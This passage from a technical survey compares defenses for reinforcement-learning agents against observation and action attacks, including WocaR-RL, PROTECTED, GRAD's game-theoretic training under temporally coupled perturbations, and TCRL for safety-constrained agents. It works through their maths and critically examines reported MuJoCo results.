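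The WocaR-RL agents in this test also behaved much like ordinary agents. They had the highest natural rewards of the six methods on Halfcheetah (5666) and Walker2d (6403), but almost no protection. If smoothing was missing, the result shows that the worst-attack critic is not enough by itself, which contradicts the original ablation on Hopper. The result would then be much weaker evidence about the complete method.

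Other differences could have contributed. These agents had no memory and trained for 2 million steps on a newer version of the simulator. Andam and colleagues also replaced the fixed perturbation of 0.01 in the original code with one that grows to the full attack budget. This is closer to the theory, but it gives the critic wider and looser bounds.

### Paying for protection when nobody attacks

Even if WocaR-RL is as robust as the original paper reports, it may be the wrong choice where attacks are rare. Liang and colleagues report that its reward without attacks on Walker2d is 4156, compared with 5251 for RADIAL and 4472 for an ordinary PPO agent. It also earns 15% less than the ordinary agent on Halfcheetah and 2% less on Ant, but more on Hopper.

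Whether this is worth paying depends on how often attacks happen. Under PA-AD on Walker2d, WocaR-RL earns 2722 and RADIAL 1395. If a fraction p of episodes are under that attack and the rest are undisturbed, WocaR-RL has the higher average when

4156(1 − p) + 2722p > 5251(1 − p) + 1395p

which requires p to be above about 45%. Against the weaker MAD attack, no value of p favors WocaR-RL, because RADIAL earns more under that attack too (4494 against 4177).

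The weight on the worst-attack value controls this trade-off. Liang and colleagues leave the weight to the user, who has to choose it before knowing what attacks will come.

Li and colleagues dispute that such a trade-off is necessary. They prove that the policy with the highest natural reward is also the best policy under attack if the best action is the same for the true state and for every false observation within the budget. They argue that states violating this condition are rare, but rare states can still matter a great deal if an attacker can steer the agent into them. The theorem also assumes a finite set of actions. A robot with continuous controls usually has a slightly different best action in each state, so the condition would fail almost everywhere.

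### PROTECTED: choosing among several policies at test time

Huang's group took up the objection in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024), an ICLR paper co-written by Yongyuan Liang and Yanchao Sun from the WocaR-RL team. They note that a real attacker may first have to get past well-protected sensors, and that the strongest attack is hard to learn, so a defense built only for the worst case can be too cautious. Their method, PROTECTED, trains several policies and shifts between them after deployment based on the reward each one earns.

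The aim is to keep regret low. Regret is the reward the agent misses by not having used the best single policy from the start:

Regret(T) = max over π of Σ [ J(π, νₜ) − J(πₜ, νₜ) ], summed over episodes t = 1 to T

Here J is the expected reward of an episode, νₜ is the attacker in episode t, and πₜ is the policy the agent used in that episode. The attacker may change its strategy between episodes or not attack at all.

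Liu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can keep regret low in every problem if regret is measured against all possible policies. Their proof uses a case where the attacker makes the agent confuse states with very different rewards and consequences. A small attack budget might rule this out. PROTECTED avoids the problem by comparing the agent only with a small set of policies prepared in advance.

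Each policy in the set starts with the same weight. Before an episode, the agent draws one at random according to the weights, and afterwards it uses the episode's total reward to update them:

weight of π ∝ exp(η × sum of π's estimated rewards so far)

where η sets how quickly the weights change. The estimate for the policy just used is its reward divided by the probability of drawing it, and the estimate for every other policy is zero. Dividing by the probability makes up for the episodes in which a policy is not drawn. The neural networks themselves stay fixed, so adapting takes very little computation.

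In Walker2d, for example, if the set held the RADIAL and WocaR-RL agents from the 2022 tests, it could come closer to the better reward in each condition than either agent could alone. The weights would move towards RADIAL, which earned 5251, when there was no attack, and towards WocaR-RL, which earned 2722, under a steady PA-AD attack.

PROTECTED trains its own set of policies, one after another, and looks for policies that add something to the set. A policy is dominated, and so not worth adding, if some random mixture of the existing ones does at least as well against every attacker. A larger set is more likely to contain a good answer to any given attack, but the agent then needs longer to find it. For K policies and episodes of H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, Liu and colleagues give this guarantee:

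average regret per episode ≤ 2H · √(K ln K / T) + gap

The gap is the most that any policy outside the set could gain over the best one inside it, against any attacker. Excluding this gap, the guaranteed limit on the shortfall drops below 10% of the largest possible reward after about 550 episodes with two policies and about 3,200 with five. Learning may be faster in practice, since the guarantee holds even for the least favorable sequence of attackers.

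In MuJoCo experiments, Liu and colleagues report that PROTECTED improved both natural reward and reward under attack, and that it adapted to attackers that changed over time. It must observe its total reward after each episode and needs enough episodes to learn from, so an attacker who strikes only once can do the damage before PROTECTED adjusts its weights.

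## Attacks that change gradually, and training as a game

In an ordinary observation attack with a budget of 0.15, an attacker could add 0.15 to a joint's reading at one step and subtract 0.15 at the next. Liang and colleagues argue in the GRAD paper that real disturbances rarely reverse so abruptly. A wind blowing hard to the southeast, for example, is unlikely to blow to the northwest a moment later. They therefore define temporally coupled perturbations, which can change only a little from one step to the next.

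### A limit on the change between steps

Call the attacker's change to the observation at step t pₜ, so that pₜ = s̃ₜ − sₜ. A temporally coupled attacker has to respect two limits:

‖pₜ‖ ≤ ε and ‖pₜ₊₁ − pₜ‖ ≤ ε̄

The first bound, ε, is the ordinary attack budget. The second, ε̄, is usually a fifth of ε, though Liang and colleagues sometimes used a tenth on the smaller robots. In one dimension, with ε = 0.15 and ε̄ = 0.03, an attacker needs ten steps to swing from +0.15 to −0.15, while an attacker without the second bound can do it in one. If ε̄ is 2ε or more, the second bound has no effect, because two changes within the budget can't differ by more than 2ε. The same definition covers action attacks, in which the attacker alters the agent's motor commands instead of its observations.

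Earlier work had used other forms of coupling. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) studied planning when the rewards and transition probabilities are uncertain. The usual approach assumes that every state turns out as badly as possible at once, which produces very cautious plans. The paper instead capped the number of deviations, so that a helicopter's route, for example, has to survive a storm or two but not a storm at every step. A textbook treatment, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), still describes this model as popular.

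When deviations can depend on what has happened so far, Mannor and colleagues solve the problem by adding the number of remaining deviations to the state. WocaR-RL's recursion could similarly handle gradual attacks by including the previous perturbation in the state, but on Ant this would add 111 numbers to the critic's input.

The phrase "temporally coupled" was already in use too. In *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019) gave an action attacker one budget to use over several steps. This attacker looked ahead and saved its budget for the most damaging moments, and it did much more harm than one that used the same total without planning. GRAD's definition adds a limit on how much an attack can change between consecutive steps, which neither paper has.

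### Whether gradual attacks are a new threat

Coupled attacks are in principle a weaker threat than ordinary attacks, although Liang and colleagues present them as a new challenge that existing defenses fail to meet. The ordinary budget permits every coupled attack and many others, so the best ordinary attacker must do at least as much damage to a given agent as the best coupled one.

In the experiments, however, WocaR-RL scored lower under temporally coupled attacks than under ordinary ones. An earlier preprint of the paper, *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023), lists scores that the final version only plots. On Humanoid, a two-legged MuJoCo body with 376 numbers in each observation, WocaR-RL scored 2236 under the best ordinary attack and 1974 under the best coupled one, or 12% less. On the other four tasks,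 its score was between 2% and 11% lower under the coupled attack.

An ordinary attacker could have made the same changes as the coupled one. So the ordinary learned attackers had not found the worst case, and WocaR-RL's scores against them made it look more robust than it was.

Liang and colleagues give two reasons why the restriction might help the attacker. A steady push to one side may be harder to recover from than alternating pushes, and a narrower range of choices makes a good attack easier to find. Both reasons are plausible, but they imply that coupling is a better way to search for ordinary attacks.

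Their own test of different step bounds supports the same conclusion. Against WocaR-RL, the coupled attack did the most damage with ε̄ at 0.02, and loosening the bound towards 0.1 made it less effective. A perfect attacker would do at least as well under a looser bound, so the decline must come from the difficulty of training one. Andam and colleagues' finding that attackers depend heavily on their training settings fits this explanation. Coupled attackers are therefore worth including in any robustness test, even if the real threat has no such restriction.

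Coupling could also allow agents to be less cautious, which was Mannor and colleagues' original motive. An agent that faces only gradual disturbances doesn't need to prepare for sudden ones, so it should earn a higher natural reward. In the preprint, however, GRAD's natural reward is 7% below WocaR-RL's on Hopper and within 4% of it on the other tasks.

### Keeping every opponent

GRAD (Game-theoretic Response approach for Adversarial Defense) treats training as a zero-sum game between the agent and an attacker, in which any reward the agent loses is the attacker's gain. It seeks a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. GRAD approximates this equilibrium with Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO), an algorithm that keeps a growing population of policies for each player.

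An invented example shows why old policies are worth keeping. Two agent policies, A and B, earn these rewards against two attackers:

| | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 3000 | 1000 |
| Policy B | 1500 | 2500 |

Suppose each player responds only to its opponent's latest policy, roughly as in ATLA. When the agent uses policy A, its opponent switches to attacker 2. The agent then switches to policy B, the opponent goes back to attacker 1, and the agent returns to A, in a cycle that can repeat forever.

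Policy B is the safer single choice, with a guaranteed reward of 1500. But the agent can do better by choosing at random before each episode. If it plays A a third of the time, its average reward is

- ⅓ × 3000 + ⅔ × 1500 = 2000 against attacker 1
- ⅓ × 1000 + ⅔ × 2500 = 2000 against attacker 2

No other mixture guarantees more, because an attacker that uses each of its policies half the time limits both A and B to 2000. This pair of mixtures is therefore the equilibrium of the small game.

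GRAD then tries to improve on it:

1. It trains a new agent policy against attackers drawn from the attacker's mixture.
2. It trains a new attacker against policies drawn from the agent's mixture.
3. It adds both to the populations, runs them against the existing opponents to fill in the table, and computes the new equilibrium.

Suppose the agent's mixture averages 2000 against the attacker's mixture. If the new policy averages 2400 against the attacker's mixture, the agent could gain 400 by switching to it. If the new attacker reduces the agent's mixture to 1700, the attacker could gain 300 by switching. Exploitability is the sum of these possible gains, here 700, and it is zero at an equilibrium.

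In the observation experiments, the attacker is PA-AD, subject to both limits. Liang and colleagues raise ε and ε̄ from zero to their full values over the first half of training, so that the agent doesn't face the strongest attacks before it has learned to walk.

The guarantee of 2000 depends on the attacker not knowing which policy the agent drew. An attacker that knew could hold A to 1000 and B to 1500, for an average of 1333. GRAD's pseudocode returns a mixture, but the paper doesn't specify whether the agents it tested were mixtures or single networks.

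### What the convergence proof covers

Liang and colleagues prove that GRAD reaches an approximate equilibrium if episodes have a finite length and the number of discrete actions is fixed.

The first shows that training can safely stop when the newly trained policies gain little. Suppose each new policy comes within δ/4 of the best possible response. If their combined gain is below δ/2, the best possible responses would together gain less than δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/4 = δ, so neither player can improve by more than δ.

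The second part shows that the process must reach this point. If both new policies were already in the populations, they could not improve on the current equilibrium, so every round that doesn't end the process must add at least one policy that was missing. There are only finitely many deterministic policies, so the process must end, at the latest when it has added them all.

However, the number of policies can be enormous. Even without memory, an agent with ten states and four actions has 4¹⁰, or about a million. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) constructs games in which double oracle, the basic version of PSRO with exact best responses, is extremely slow. (This is Brian Hu Zhang, not the Zhang of SA-PPO, and Sandholm is also a co-author of GRAD.)

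In one of these games, both players name a number, and the larger number wins one point, or two points if it is larger by exactly one. The best reply to an opponent who never goes above 7 is therefore 8, and the populations climb one number at a time. If the players spell out their numbers as k binary digits, the game has only about k states, but the algorithm needs about 2ᵏ rounds, which is roughly a billion for thirty digits. Zhang and Sandholm note that tens or hundreds of rounds usually suffice on the large games people have tried.

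More basically, the proof doesn't apply to GRAD's own experiments. MuJoCo robots have continuous controls and observations, so there are infinitely many policies, and the argument that the process must end fails. The first part of the proof could still apply, but only if PPO finds nearly the best response every time, which nobody can check on a robot with 376 inputs. Liang and colleagues also don't report how exploitable their final agents and attackers were. The case for GRAD on these tasks therefore rests on its scores.

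### Scores on five simulated robots

Liang and colleagues trained each method ten times and reported the agent of median robustness, averaged over 100 episodes, after training new attackers against it from scratch. The preprint gives these rewards under observation attacks:

| Task | WocaR-RL, ordinary | GRAD, ordinary | WocaR-RL, coupled | GRAD, coupled | GRAD's lead, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
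| Hopper | 2570 | 2899 | 2298 | 2867 | 25% |
| Walker2d | 2715 | 3108 | 2562 | 2945 | 15% |
| Halfcheetah | 4225 | 4447 | 4136 | 4526 | 9% |
| Ant | 3145 | 3397 | 3046 | 3519 | 16% |
| Humanoid | 2236 | 2787 | 1974 | 2864 | 45% |

WocaR-RL was the best of the earlier methods in every row. GRAD beat it under ordinary attacks as well, by 5% to 25%, although GRAD had trained only against coupled attacks.

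The published paper gives GRAD's average lead under coupled observation attacks as 45%. In the preprint, the lead is "up to 45%", which is the Humanoid result, and the average over the five tasks is 22%. The final version probably left out the words "up to". Its table for a related attack, in which the limit on change applies to the mean of the last ten perturbations, supports the lower figure. The average lead over the best competitor there is 19%. GRAD's reward exceeded WocaR-RL's by much more on Humanoid (2736 to 2017) than on Halfcheetah (4439 to 4228).

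The published paper also highlights Humanoid for action attacks, reporting that GRAD leads by 17% under ordinary attacks and 40% under coupled ones. The preprint reports similar leads on Humanoid (20% and 33%), but leads of only 1% to 7% on the other four tasks under ordinary action attacks. GRAD's advantage seems largest on Humanoid, the most complex body.

Mixed attackers tamper with both observations and actions. Liang and colleagues report that GRAD came first on all five tasks under ordinary mixed attacks, leading by more than 20% on Humanoid. Under coupled mixed attacks, they report leads of 30% on several tasks and at least 10% on all five. They make the same claim in the preprint about an earlier attacker that had to choose between observations and actions at each step, but the preprint's table shows leads of only 4% on Halfcheetah and 6% on Ant.

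GRAD also coped fairly well with changes it had not trained for. Liang and colleagues altered the robots' bodies and compared GRAD with RNAC, a method designed for mismatches between the training simulator and the real environment. On Hopper with a stiffer leg joint, GRAD scored 2692 and the better of two RNAC versions scored 2359. On Walker2d with a stiffer foot joint, the two methods scored nearly the same (4204 and 4129). Restricting an actuator in Halfcheetah's back hurt both badly. GRAD's score fell from 6047 to 1369, still above RNAC's 1143.

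### What the extra training buys

GRAD trained for 10 million steps on Hopper, Walker2d and Halfcheetah and for 20 million on Ant and Humanoid. The ATLA baselines trained for between 2 and 10 million steps, depending on the difficulty of the task. On a single V100, an Nvidia data-center chip from 2017, GRAD took about 20 hours on the three simpler robots and 40 on the other two.

This makes it hard to tell how much the game contributes. The most informative comparison is with a version of PA-ATLA that also trained against coupled attackers. Under coupled attacks, it earned 2286 on Hopper and 1462 on Humanoid, far below GRAD and slightly below WocaR-RL on Hopper. So training against coupled attackers can't alone explain GRAD's scores. But GRAD also keeps populations of policies and trains for longer than this baseline, and Liang and colleagues did not compare the two after equal numbers of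 steps. In the WocaR-RL experiments, longer training greatly improved PA-ATLA on Ant, so some of the gap may come from the extra steps.

All of GRAD's tests used simulated robots that observe a list of numbers. Liang and colleagues leave pixel-based agents and real-world tests to future work.

### TCRL: gradual attacks on agents with safety limits

Some agents have to earn reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a threshold, such as a robot's penalty for entering hazardous areas. *TCRL* trains such agents to withstand gradual attacks, using WocaR-RL's worst-attack critic with cost in place of reward. The printed training target takes a minimum where the definition calls for a maximum, so it would estimate the lowest cost an attacker could cause instead of the highest. Two further constraints keep rewards from following a pattern over time that an attacker could learn and exploit.

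The attack differs from GRAD's in that its step bound grows:

ε̄ₜ = ε̄ₜ₋₁ + α‖pₜ₋₁‖

With ε = 0.15, a starting bound of 0.03 and, say, α = 0.1, an attacker at full strength would reach a bound of 0.30 after 18 steps. That is 2ε, so from then on the attack is an ordinary one. TCRL's critic always covers every action that the ordinary budget allows. This is safe by the subset argument, but it makes no use of the coupling.

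In the tests, a simulated ball and a simulated car each had to circle a hazard in one task and run between two boundaries in another. The strongest competitor trained against an ordinary attacker that tries to maximize cost. Under the coupled attack, TCRL had a lower cost than this competitor on all four tasks: 3.84 versus 25.32 for the circling ball, 1.56 versus 29.32 for the running ball, 2.38 versus 2.80 for the circling car, and 0.18 versus 0.36 for the running car. It also earned more reward on each task.

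The ordinary cost-maximizing attack, though, caused TCRL higher costs than the coupled attack on every task, including 15.56 for the circling ball. Judged by highest cost under any attack, TCRL is safer on the two ball tasks and its competitor is safer on the two car tasks. The coupled attack was also meant to reduce reward, but TCRL earned more under it than with no attack (900 against 760 for the running car). The paper attributes this increase to TCRL's cautious policy, but the increase also means the attack failed to reduce reward.

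*TCRL* appeared at the AAMAS 2026 conference as a three-page abstract, and its experiments do not include GRAD.
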